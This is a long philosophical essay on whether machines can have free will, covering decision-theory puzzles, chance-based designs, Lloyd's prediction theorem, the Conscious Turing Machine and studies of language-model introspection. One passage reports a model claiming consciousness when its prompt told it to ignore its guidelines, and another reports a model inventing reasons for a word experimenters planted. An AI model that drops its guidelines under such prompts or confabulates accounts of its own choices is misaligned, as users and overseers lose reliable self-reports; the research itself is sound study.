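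McCarthy and Hayes cut a machine's output wires to find out what it could do, and decision theorists do something similar with equations. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out a method that deletes the equation determining the action and replaces the action with a constant in the remaining equations. In the five-and-ten problem, this means removing the agent's program and writing in 5 or 10, which gives a payoff of the same amount. Proofs about the agent's behaviour cannot interfere with this calculation because it no longer includes the agent's program.

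The method requires someone to decide where to cut. Soares and Fallenstein note that a sufficiently detailed description of a computer contains transistors, with no single item labelled "the action", and that the boundary is harder to draw if the agent spreads itself over several machines. Cutting off the action may also leave out side effects of choosing it. If some actions take more computation to choose than others, that computation might overheat the agent, and a model that simply fills in the chosen action could miss this.

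Copies of the agent cause a more fundamental problem. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. An agent that cuts off only its own action treats the other program's chance of cooperating as a fixed number p. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects, and so does its copy. Each gets 1, when both would have got 2 by cooperating. Many decision theorists think defection is rational even here, because neither choice causes the other. Soares and Fallenstein object that the calculation relies on outcomes in which identical programs do different things, which is impossible.

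An agent could try to cut out every copy of itself, but it would first have to find them all. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem. Demski and Garrabrant similarly argue that the right answer looks obvious to a reader because whoever writes down the five-and-ten problem has already divided the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work".

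### Where the theory stands

One proposal is to change what the agent's algorithm returns wherever it runs, instead of changing the output of one piece of hardware. Both copies in the prisoner's dilemma would then cooperate. But what a program returns is a matter of logic, so asking what would follow if it returned something else is like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory way to answer such questions. Another idea is to use the lengths of proofs to separate genuine consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this method gives an answer that seems plainly wrong.

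Other researchers let the agent treat its own choice as evidence about the world. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) argues for this because one can construct a set of losing bets for any agent that does otherwise, but still calls the Troll Bridge problem "real and concerning". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach into an extensive mathematical theory in which agents predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Such an agent expects an exact copy of itself to do as it does, so it cooperates with the copy. If the agent initially gives the true world some probability, its predictions converge on what actually happens. But this convergence does not by itself correct a mistaken belief about an action the agent never takes, and the five-and-ten problem is about such beliefs.

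*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, that models its own actions and its observations together. The paper proves that this agent can fail to learn even a world that repeats each action back to it, if an adversary chooses the actions. It is unknown whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. Adjusting its probabilities so that they add up to one allows it to learn any deterministic world. Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older variant that uses "reflective" oracles to reason consistently about agents like itself, though it assumes unlimited computing power.

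Systems trained by trial and error usually take the ten without any of this theory. A simple reinforcement learner estimates the reward for each action and adjusts the estimate after every reward it gets. As it tries both notes, its estimates approach 5 and 10. As *Troll Bridge* notes, it doesn't reason about proofs of what it will do, so it doesn't need Nesov's rule, but it does have to explore. If it starts with an estimate of 0 for the ten and never tries it, it will keep taking the five, just as the proof-searching agent does. Trying the ten once would start to correct the learner's estimate, whereas more time to think doesn't help the proof-searching agent.

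The learner's estimates record what followed an action in the past, so they reliably predict what would follow now only if the world hasn't changed. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when other agents are learning too. They also point out that agents built on large pretrained models already predict actions and observations together, which makes them more like Emmy than a simple learner is. A language-model agent can write predictions about its own behaviour in the same text in which it compares its options. Even if it never searches for a formal proof, it could reject a good option because choosing that option would seem out of character.

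## Programs that use chance or resist prediction

Nesov's rule stops an agent from proving what it will do, but an outsider who knows the agent's code can still predict its actions. Other researchers have thought that a free agent should also be hard for outsiders to predict. Alan Turing discussed the idea in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC radio talk. He said that a machine that imitated a brain would have to appear to have free will, and that one way to arrange this was to make its behaviour depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that real chance was unnecessary, because a machine can seem random to anyone who doesn't know the details of its construction. He did not think that a random element would solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think.

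### A second choice at random

Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, makes chance part of the definition. An agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another choice at random. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a place up to ten kilometres away. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is nice. On a sunny day it chooses to walk. A switch then either leaves this choice alone or starts a random draw among driving, cycling, walking and an "empty choice", which means staying put. If the four options are equally likely, the agent gives up its walk in three draws out of four. If the draw returns walking, the agent has still exercised its free will, because Sanchis requires only that the predictable choice, the switch and the draw take place.

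Sanchis argues that the predictable step alone would make the agent no different from an accounting program, and that the random step alone would make it erratic. Sanchis intends the model to improve on two-stage models of free will like William James's, in which an agent generates possibilities, perhaps partly by chance, then evaluates them and selects one. A chess program fits that description, so Sanchis concludes that two-stage models are too easy to satisfy. But a programmer could make a chess program satisfy the new definition too, by having it sometimes discard its best move and play a random legal one, and it is hard to see why playing worse in this way would make the program freer.

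The definition is also less precise than it looks. Sanchis calls a component unpredictable if the same inputs can produce different outputs at different times, and counts internal states among the inputs. The paper also allows an ordinary computer program to make the random draw. Such programs usually use a pseudorandom generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if the seed counts as an input, the draw is predictable under this definition, even though someone who doesn't know the seed can't predict it.

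In *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in Romportl, Ircing and colleagues' conference volume *Beyond AI* (2013), Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan describe free will as a force that sets its own purposes and can change its intentions "deliberately and unpredictably". They compare it to a driver who can leave the usual route at any time because of feelings that may not be logical. They find McCarthy's model too simple for a machine with human-like general intelligence, and argue that a system that only derives new rules from old ones cannot reach an original understanding of anything. They built no system, but as a next step they propose giving a machine genuine chance through a quantum random generator, whose output no algorithm can exactly reproduce, so that it could at any time decide "in a completely illogical way".

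A quantum generator would satisfy the "unpredictably" in this definition but not the "deliberately". Krausová and Hazan also describe a mechanism that might do more to satisfy "deliberately". According to the neuroscientist Peter Tse, a neuron responds only when its input meets certain criteria, and neurons can quickly reset these criteria after a decision. A person's decision now can therefore change how they respond later. A program's decisions could also change its later responses, without any random element.

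### Doing otherwise when challenged

The physicist Mark Hadley (2018), in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, denies that unpredictability is a sign of free will. He imagines a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea whenever someone inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. A wheel and a lever could make it drink every other time. Ten cogs with ten possible gear ratios each would give it ten billion internal states and make its behaviour very hard to guess. The designer could instead use a table of random numbers, a clock that counts nanoseconds, or a quantum device. If the mechanism were sealed in a box, nobody could tell which kind it was from a reasonable number of decisions. Someone could also record the quantum device's output and cut it into a cogwheel. Nobody credits the automaton with free will, however unpredictable it becomes.

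Hadley's own design starts with an ordinary goal-seeking program, which gives weights to several goals and picks the action that serves them best. Hadley adds another goal, "independence", which the program satisfies by responding to a challenge to do otherwise. Suppose the program always signs its name with its right hand because that is easier. If someone asks whether it could use its left, independence outweighs the extra effort, and it switches hands. The program could also generate such challenges for itself, and all of this can be deterministic.

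Hadley's test for free will is to challenge an agent to do something rare and of no apparent value to it. For example, one could dare an alien stepping out of a rocket to put its hand near a flame. In an article for The Conversation, Hadley says he would take it as evidence of free will if the alien did so, since "no robot would be programmed to do that". But a robot that obeyed orders would pass the test, and a person would fail it if they saw no reason to risk a burn. This kind of independence can also make an agent easy to control. Anyone who knew about the goal could stop the program from taking the biscuit by asking whether it had to.

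The test gives a better answer about Luke, the agoraphobic, than the conditional reading of alternative possibilities does, because a challenge will not make him leave the house. But a challenge will not make a contented person jump off a cliff either, so the test still fails to distinguish someone who can't do something from someone who doesn't want to. Hadley suggests testing whether audiences attribute free will to cartoon characters that respond to challenges. That experiment would show what makes people see free will in a character, which is most of what he wants to explain, but the character might not have it.

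### A random walk through memory

The most developed design that uses chance is projective simulation, a learning method that Briegel and De las Cuevas (2012) introduced in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, the physicist Hans Briegel (2011) argues that this method gives a machine a primitive kind of freedom. He contrasts a sea slug, whose memory only adjusts its reflexes, with animals whose more complex memory lets them recall something without acting on it. These animals don't have to react at once to whatever is in front of them, but if they only replay their memories, their past still fixes what they do. Briegel therefore wants a machine's memory to vary what it replays before the machine acts.

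This memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of experience such as a remembered sight or movement. When the agent perceives something, the matching clip becomes active. That clip then activates one of the clips linked to it, with a probability that depends on the strength of the link. This random walk continues until it reaches a clip that triggers an action.

Briegel and De las Cuevas illustrate the method with a game in which a defender guards a row of doors. An attacker shows the defender an arrow, disappears, and reappears at the next door to the left or right. The defender has to get there first, but doesn't know at the start what the arrows mean. In the simplest version, its memory links a clip for each arrow to one clip for moving left and another for moving right. Every link has a weight, which starts at 1. The probability of following a link is its weight divided by the total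 weight of the links leaving the same clip:

p(left, given the arrow) = weight of left link ÷ (weight of left link + weight of right link)

At first the probability of moving left is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2, and moving right is equally likely. Suppose the defender moves left and blocks the attacker. The reward adds 1 to the weight of the link the defender followed, so the weights are now 2 and 1. The next time the defender sees this arrow, it will move left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3. A second success would change the probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4. A wrong move adds nothing to either weight.

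The program can also forget. After each round, it moves every weight back towards 1 by a fixed fraction of the distance. If the fraction is 1/50, a weight of 2 falls to 1.98 after a round in which its link earns no reward. Forgetting limits how well the defender can eventually play, but it helps the defender adapt when the world changes. When Briegel and De las Cuevas reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, defenders that forgot very little took longer to adapt.

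The defender described so far draws one move without comparing it with the other, so it does not deliberate. A more elaborate version can check a move before making it. The program marks each link according to whether it last led to a reward. If the walk reaches a move through a link without a favourable mark, the defender can start again, up to a set number of attempts. After one success, a defender with two attempts will move left with probability 1 − (1/3)², or 8/9, instead of 2/3. This is closer to deliberation, although the defender takes the first move with a favourable mark instead of comparing all the moves.

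The walk can also pass through other memories on its way to an action. If a defender has learned what red arrows mean and then sees a blue one, its walk can jump to the red arrow of the same shape and use what it learned from that arrow. If these links grow too strong, the walk may go back and forth between the two arrows for so long that the defender reaches the door too late.

The agent can depart further from its past experience by creating new clips. In a larger version of the game, players can move up and down as well as left and right, and at some point the attacker starts to move diagonally. When one symbol often activates two different movements, such as "right" and "up", the program can merge them into a new clip. The defender has never moved diagonally, but its walk can now end in a diagonal move, and if the move works, the reward strengthens the link to it. Briegel says such an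 agent acts under the influence of "ideas" it has generated itself. He does not claim that it is conscious or that the model explains human freedom.

### Chance proposes, evaluation selects

Briegel himself raised the main objection to putting chance into simpler machines. A machine that follows a deterministic program seems to be a slave to it, and adding random numbers only makes the machine "the slave of a random program", a phrase he got from Sandu Popescu. Two defenders could have exactly the same memories and the same 2/3 chance of moving left. If one moves left and the other right, nothing about either explains the difference. The random choice seems no more the defender's own than a determined one would be, and perhaps less.

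Briegel replied that it matters what the chance does. Random changes to an electronic circuit may stop it working, but in projective simulation, chance produces variations on behaviour that has worked before, and the agent can explore them in memory before it tries them in the world. This explains why chance is useful to the agent, but the objection was about whether the choice is the agent's own. Briegel says that the agent generates the variations itself, because the random process takes place entirely within its memory. Being inside the agent doesn't seem to be enough to make the process the agent's own, since the device Black put in Jones's brain was inside Jones too.

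A better reply comes from two-stage models, in which chance affects only which options come to mind and the person then chooses among them according to their own values. Someone deciding where to eat, for example, may happen to remember a restaurant they haven't visited for years, and go there because they like the food. A choice made this way seems just as much the person's own as it would if every option had come to mind deterministically.

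Briegel says that his proposal might count as a two-stage model, but in it chance selects moves as well as proposing them. If a defender has a weight of 2 on the right move and 1 on the wrong move, chance selects the wrong one a third of the time. Most of the evaluation comes afterwards, when a reward changes the weights. The two-stage model therefore fits the way the defender's habits develop over many rounds better than it fits any single move. A designer could make it fit single moves too by letting the random walk collect several possible moves and then having the defender take the one with the best record.

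Hadley thinks that even a proper two-stage model is not enough for free will. Someone could connect a radioactive source to a simple processor, but the result would be a kind of Geiger counter, which nobody considers free. Defenders of two-stage models can answer that a Geiger counter doesn't evaluate options. They would have more trouble with a chess program that used radioactive decay to decide which moves to examine, since it would evaluate those moves and choose the best.

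The defender would learn just as fast and come up with the same sorts of new moves if a good pseudorandom generator replaced the random process. At each step of its walk, the defender needs a number between 0 and 1, and might move left if the number is below 2/3. The generator can supply these numbers as well as a quantum device can. If the defender used a recording of the quantum device's output, it would make exactly the same moves as it would with the device itself. Briegel accepts that the principles of projective simulation may not require quantum mechanics, but calls quantum mechanics a "safeguard" that ensures true indeterminism. In *Flashback*, the biologist Björn Brembs (2013) welcomed Briegel's paper, but he thinks it doesn't matter whether the tiny disturbances that make an animal's behaviour variable come from quantum effects or from heat.

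The two-stage reply shows that chance need not take control away from an agent. But it works equally well for a deterministic machine with a pseudorandom generator, so it gives no reason to think that real chance adds control. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell's 2025 defence of libertarianism, argues similarly that indeterminism can't make people's choices more up to them. Briegel and Müller (2015) can accept much of this, because they use projective simulation to defend the weaker claim that libertarian free will is coherent. Their later book, *Projective Simulation in Action* (2025), focuses on agency, which they treat as a precondition of free will.

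A libertarian could still insist on the quantum device. If quantum mechanics is indeterministic, a machine with such a device could do either of two things in exactly the same circumstances, and so would meet the categorical reading of alternative possibilities. Hadley infers that indeterminism is irrelevant because nobody could detect it in an agent's decisions, but this doesn't follow. An engineer could inspect the machine to see what kind of generator it uses, and a difference can matter even if it never shows in behaviour, just as it matters whether a banknote is genuine or a perfect forgery.

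The requirement becomes too easy to meet, which is a problem for the libertarian. Greedy John would meet it if he used a quantum coin toss to choose between two equal sums of money, but this wouldn't make him a better candidate for free will. Most libertarians would add that the agent must control which of the open possibilities comes about. A random generator doesn't provide that control, and it is unclear what an engineer could add that would.

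### Free choices that others can predict

List rejects unpredictability as a requirement for free will, and his discussion of Martin Luther suggests why. Luther was called on to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, but he reaffirmed it and allegedly said that he could do no other. Dennett took this as a free act by someone who had no alternative. List thinks that Luther did have one, but could not have taken it without abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Anyone who knew those values well could have predicted his answer without removing any of his options.

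Predictability helps to show that something is an agent. Dennett counted a system as an agent of a sort if people can usefully predict much of its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, not as its definition. On either view, a machine that behaved mostly at random would be a poor candidate for agency, because its goals would explain little of what it did. The behaviour of the agent in Sanchis's example makes sense as long as it walks in the sunshine and drives in the rain. When the random draw makes it drive on a sunny day, its reasons for walking have made no difference, so by List's standard of causal control it has less free will at that moment.

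An accurate prediction doesn't require determinism, although an incompatibilist may reply that if someone could predict a choice with certainty, only one choice was possible. Someone may be right every time that an honest friend will return a lost wallet, even if it is physically possible for the friend to keep it. Conversely, the cogs in Hadley's automaton are deterministic, but someone who sees only whether it drinks its tea may never work out the pattern.

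Predictions based on a person's brain may seem more threatening to free will than predictions based on their character. Brembs discusses experiments in which researchers used brain scans to predict which of two options people would choose. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. He argues that even perfect predictions of this kind would leave the decision with the person, because the researchers would be watching part of the process by which that person's brain decides. A libertarian would still object if the brain's initial state had already fixed the outcome, whether or not anyone had scanned it.

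## Machines that would believe they are free

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that people feel free because they cannot know their own decisions in advance, even if a neuroscientist with a brain scanner might. He argues that a machine could be in the same position. He proposes a test, based on a theorem about prediction, for whether something is likely to believe it has free will, but he does not try to settle whether anyone actually has it.

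### No method is always quicker than the decider

A "decider" is anything that takes in the information needed for a decision, processes it and produces the decision. Lloyd assumes that a computer could in principle simulate any decider, because it could simulate the laws of physics. He keeps the proof simple by using deciders that only answer yes or no. Each has a deadline, which depends on the lengths of its program and of the question, and no answer by the deadline counts as a no. Since deciders are programs, one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number the questions in the same way.

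1. Suppose that a program, the predictor, can work out any decider's answer to any question before that decider's deadline, with a few steps to spare.
2. Use the predictor to build a contrary decider. Given question k, it runs the predictor to find out how decider k would answer question k, then gives the opposite answer.
3. The contrary decider is itself a program, so it has a number. Call this number c.
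4. Put question c to the contrary decider. It runs the predictor on decider c, which is itself, and gives the opposite of the predicted answer. Reversing the answer uses only the spare steps, so it meets its deadline.
5. The predictor was therefore wrong about decider c, so no predictor of this kind can exist.

The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Lloyd's own sketch leaves out the extra steps, and counting them weakens his result slightly, from "some predictions take longer than the decision" to "no method is always quicker than the decision". The contrary decider makes a prediction false by acting against it, just as Nesov's rule does with a proof.

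The theorem shows that every general method for predicting decisions fails somewhere, but most decisions could still be easy to predict. Lloyd's own lunches are an example. For years he went to the same restaurant, studied the menu at length and ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order. His summary of the theorem, "You can't short cut the decision making process", is too strong, because his wife had found a short cut. He could have used it too, since he knew what he had ordered before. Something other than the theorem must explain why he felt that his choice was still open.

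### Four questions for a thermostat and a telephone

Lloyd's test consists of four yes-or-no questions that a decider puts to itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Am I able to simulate other deciders and, at least partly, myself?
4. Do I know in advance what I will decide?

A decider passes if it truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last. Lloyd thinks such a decider is likely to believe it has free will. He says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, but this seems harsh, because the theorem only rules out predicting all of one's decisions. A person who expects to choose ten dollars over five, for example, is usually right.

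A thermostat is a decider, but it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and cannot simulate anything. The operating system of a computer or smartphone comes much closer to passing Lloyd's test. It decides which programs run, when to interrupt them and how much memory each program, including itself, gets. With enough extra memory, it could simulate any other computer. It also has to run its algorithms to determine what they will decide, and programmers could enable it to answer questions about all this. Lloyd concludes that it "seems to possess all the criteria required for free will", though he adds that it need not be conscious.

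This conclusion goes beyond the test, which was about believing one is free, not being free. Fitting the four descriptions doesn't establish even the belief, because an operating system could fit them all without containing anything that represents it as free. Lloyd notes that someone could wire the answers "yes, yes, yes, no" into a trivial device, and replies that those who cheat on a self-administered test hurt only themselves. That is reasonable if only the test-taker cares about the result, but an engineer trying to build a machine that believes it is free would need another way to check.

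### A competition for one small memory

Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, describe the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model of a machine whose workings are supposed to produce the feeling of freedom. The model is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's comparison of consciousness to a theatre, in which a large audience in the dark watches a small stage.

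The audience consists of more than ten million processors, each with its own speciality, such as playing chess or producing speech. The stage is a shared memory that holds one short item at a time. At every tick of a clock, each processor submits a weighted item, which may be a question, a suggestion or an answer. The items compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. If one item has a value of 3 in the competition and the other has 1, the stronger item wins with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. With ten million processors, the tournament has 24 rounds. The winner enters the shared memory, and at the next tick the machine broadcasts it to every processor.

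On the Blums' definition, the machine is conscious of an item when the item is broadcast to all the processors. Processors can also form direct links if their messages are often useful to each other, and the machine is not conscious of what they exchange over these links. The Blums compare this to learning to ride a bicycle, which takes conscious thought at first and very little later. They acknowledge that calling the broadcast "conscious" does not prove that the machine is conscious in the ordinary sense.

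### Free will, its exercise and the feeling of it

This machine cannot violate physics, so it lacks free will as the Blums define it, but it can exercise free will by choosing the option it believes most useful. In their paper on free will, the Blums separately define the feeling of free will as the sequence of broadcast thoughts that occurs while the machine works out the consequences and usefulness of its possible actions.

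The Blums' example is a chess position in which different processors suggest different moves. A game-playing processor wins the competition with the message that there is a choice to consider carefully. The machine then broadcasts questions such as "Which move should I make, this or that?" and "If I do this, then what?" Processors compete to answer, the winning answers prompt more questions, and this continues until the machine picks a move. If someone asks how it decided, its speech processor can repeat the part of the exchange that was broadcast. It cannot report what passed over the direct links, so the decision may seem to come from nowhere. The Blums say the machine can still take credit for the move because the move came from inside it.

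The exercise of free will is almost the same as McCarthy's simple free will, and greedy John would qualify. The feeling adds to this, because McCarthy did not require an agent to know that it was choosing. But the Blums describe the feeling differently in their two papers. In their longer account of the machine, it is the conscious knowledge that one can compare courses of action and take the best. A machine might make the comparison without this knowledge, and only the knowledge resembles a belief in one's own freedom.

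Blum and Blum reject Lloyd's explanation of the feeling of freedom. They agree that the machine doesn't know its decision until it has made it, but they say it feels free because it recognizes that it has options and must keep computing to select one. They seem right that ignorance of the outcome isn't enough to produce the feeling. Someone adding up a long column of numbers can't know the total in advance either, yet doesn't feel free to choose it. Easy choices are a problem for both theories. A person offered five dollars or ten knows immediately which to take, and still feels free to take either. Lloyd can't explain this by ignorance, and on the Blums' first definition the feeling should end as soon as the machine has nothing left to work out.

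### An override with unlimited weight

The Blums deny that a machine deliberates autonomously under their outside override, a processor whose items have infinite weight, because the machine cannot do otherwise. In 999 out of 1,000 competitions, an item valued at 999 beats an item valued at 1. As the stronger item's value grows without limit, the weaker item's chance of winning falls to zero. A threat of death may have an enormous weight, but the machine still compares it with other considerations, so its decision can be autonomous.

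"Cannot do otherwise" must have a weak meaning here, because Blum and Blum also describe a deterministic version of the machine that uses a pseudorandom generator instead of coin tosses, and on the categorical reading this version can never do otherwise. They presumably mean that once the override is in place, nothing the machine knows or prefers can change the outcome.

If only an infinite value counts as control, an operator can still largely control the machine with a high finite one. An operator who secretly gave one chess move a value of 999 would get that move into the shared memory nearly every time, though strictly speaking the machine could do otherwise. The machine would still broadcast questions about its options and would attribute the move to itself because it came from inside, so its feeling of free will would not reveal that somebody else was deciding.

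### What a justified belief shows

Blum and Blum say that a deterministic machine can "rightly and firmly believe in its own free will", although this belief is false by their own definition of free will. "Rightly" makes sense if the belief is about the exercise of free will, meaning that the machine believes it has options and will take whichever it judges best. That belief is true, and the machine has good grounds for it. But an observer can learn from it only that the machine is comparing options, which an engineer could also learn by inspecting the machine.

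The proposals are more relevant to how far human experience supports free will. Both Lloyd and the Blums quote Samuel Johnson's remark that all theory is against the freedom of the will and all experience for it. An experience supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false. If a deterministic machine would feel free simply because it compares options, feeling free is no evidence that one's choices are undetermined. A libertarian can reply that the human feeling may come from a different source than the machine's. Lloyd leaves the matter open, since he thinks a compatibilist can treat his theorem as justifying a central feature of free will and an incompatibilist can treat it as explaining an illusion.

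### A language model that says it chose freely

A language model could easily give the answers that pass Lloyd's test and add that it chose them freely. The text that models learn from contains many claims by people that they chose freely, so a model could make the same claim whatever was happening inside it. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes that a system's statement about itself counts as evidence for what it reports only if the word "I" refers to the system producing the statement and the statement depends on the state it describes.

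Šekrst studied what small open models say about being conscious and counted related phrases in their training text. The phrase "As an AI language model" never occurred in the older of two large collections used for the first stage of training, and occurred about 0.28 times per billion text fragments in the newer one. In the example dialogues used in later training, it occurred more than 2,000 times per billion. One finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25 answers. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described human activities, such as a walk by a river, in 24 of 25 entries. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. The same should hold for a model that has learned to say it has no free will. Larger models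 may answer more consistently, but training could produce that consistency too.

Researchers can also check whether a model internally treats its statements as true. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to detect this from the internal activity of models with up to 120 billion parameters. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. The same method could test a model's claim to have chosen freely. A positive result would suggest that the model believed the claim, but the model might merely have absorbed that belief from human writing.

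Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such a test on several of Anthropic's Claude models. The study recorded the internal activity that went with a particular word, then added this pattern while a model was answering a question about its own thoughts. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and correctly named the added concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an added concept, it never reported one.

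Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to free choice. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason. Adding the pattern after the forced answer did not have this effect, so the model's reply depended on some trace of its earlier activity, much as a person's might depend on remembering an intention. But the experimenter had both planted the trace and chosen the word, so the model was wrong to claim the choice as its own.

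Researchers dispute how much self-knowledge these experiments reveal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used ordinary sentences in the prompt to tell a model that it was obsessed with some topic, without changing its internal activity. Two open models that had seemed able to detect concepts added to their internal activity often reported an added concept here too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a further possible answer, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart, so they may only have detected that something was odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that large open models could detect that something had been added even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and tended to guess common, concrete words like "apple".

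In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. After its main training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. But a simple classifier reading the model's activity was right 98.3 per cent of the time at an early stage of training, when the model's own answers were no better than chance. Even before the model had any training, the classifier scored 37.2 per cent, against about 11 per cent for chance. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model that learns to report it need not have much access to the rest of its processing.

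The reports do have internal causes. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a few components in each of three small models that help determine the model's answer about where a disturbance occurred. Redirecting these components to another place in the text often changed the answer to match. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model usually denied that a concept had been added, even though its internal activity registered the addition. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with few extra false alarms. A model's answer about its own freedom might depend just as heavily on what it had recently read.

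Models do better at reporting what they weigh in a choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, each of whom gave random weights to five features of the options. One character, for example, was choosing a flat and might care about ceiling height. The training examples never stated the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers had the model make new choices for the characters and asked it how much each feature mattered. The weights it reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The original model, without this training, scored 0.10, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Training the model to report the weights for some characters raised the correlation for the others to 0.74. The model may have been drawing on stored knowledge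 about itself rather than observing its decisions as it made them, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether it was introspecting.

Models seem less able to judge how much chance affects their answers. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each fragment of text. According to *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

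"I chose freely" therefore combines claims that deserve different amounts of trust. A model's account of what it weighed can be fairly accurate, at least after suitable training. Its claim that nobody interfered deserves much less trust, given how easily Lindsey produced a false one. On the conditional reading, the claim that it could have chosen differently is about what the model would have done with other preferences or information, rather than a report of an internal state. Researchers can test it by changing the preferences or information and running the model again.

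## List's three conditions and a Minecraft agent

Christian List asks whether people have good reason to explain a machine's behaviour as the choices of an agent, and does not rely on what the machine says about itself. The philosopher Frank Martela has applied List's conditions to Voyager, a 2023 program that used a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and concluded that Voyager has free will of a kind.

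### What each condition requires

On List's definition, an entity has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its own beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

A belief here is a representation of how things are. A desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. Neither has to involve any feeling. Some critics doubt that language models have beliefs or desires even in this sense, because a model may give inconsistent answers to differently worded questions and may only produce text that fits the statistics of its training data. List answers with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann, who think accurate internal representations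 of the world could help a model predict text, just as they help a person work out how to get from Prague to Toronto. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode places and dates.

The second condition comes out of the way people explain actions. According to List, an intentional explanation makes three assumptions:

1. The agent has a choice between several options.
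2. The agent somehow evaluates these options in the light of its goals.
3. The agent takes one of them on that basis.

A political scientist who explains why somebody voted for a party assumes all three of List's conditions. Anyone who explains behaviour this way therefore assumes that the agent had alternatives. The evaluation can be anything from slow reflection to instinct, so a trained driver who brakes in time can qualify, although McCarthy's definition excluded such drivers.

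An explanation can assume something false, but List argues that people should believe in whatever their best explanations cannot do without, as physicists believe in fields. *Agential possibilities* (List, 2023) gives everyday examples, such as a taxi driver taking passengers to the address they asked for. Someone who saw the driver only as a biological machine would not know how to begin explaining this.

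For causal control, List uses a test with two counterfactuals. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if both of these are true:

1. Without that mental state, the person would not have performed the action.
2. With that mental state, the person would also have performed the action in other, similar circumstances.

Suppose a committee member raises an arm to vote "yes". Without the intention to vote "yes", the arm would have stayed down, and with the same intention in a slightly different meeting, it would still have gone up. The vote didn't depend on the exact state of the member's brain in the same way, because the arm would have gone up even if a few neurons had fired differently, as long as the intention was the same. List concludes that the intention is a better candidate for the cause of the vote than the brain state.

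### Evidence of agency, or agency itself

List takes his method from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Taking this stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from its beliefs and desires. Someone taking a physical stance would instead predict its behaviour from its material parts. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system, so for him there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs.

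Many people think this makes agency depend too much on the observer, which is why List treats successful explanations of this kind only as evidence of a real capacity. He compares them to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. A person can have a licence and drive badly, or drive well without one, and List must likewise allow that a system could look like an agent without being one.

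If Dennett is right, a builder has met the specification once people can best predict the machine by ascribing goals to it, and no inspection of its parts could show otherwise. On List's view, a machine could pass that test and still not meet the specification.

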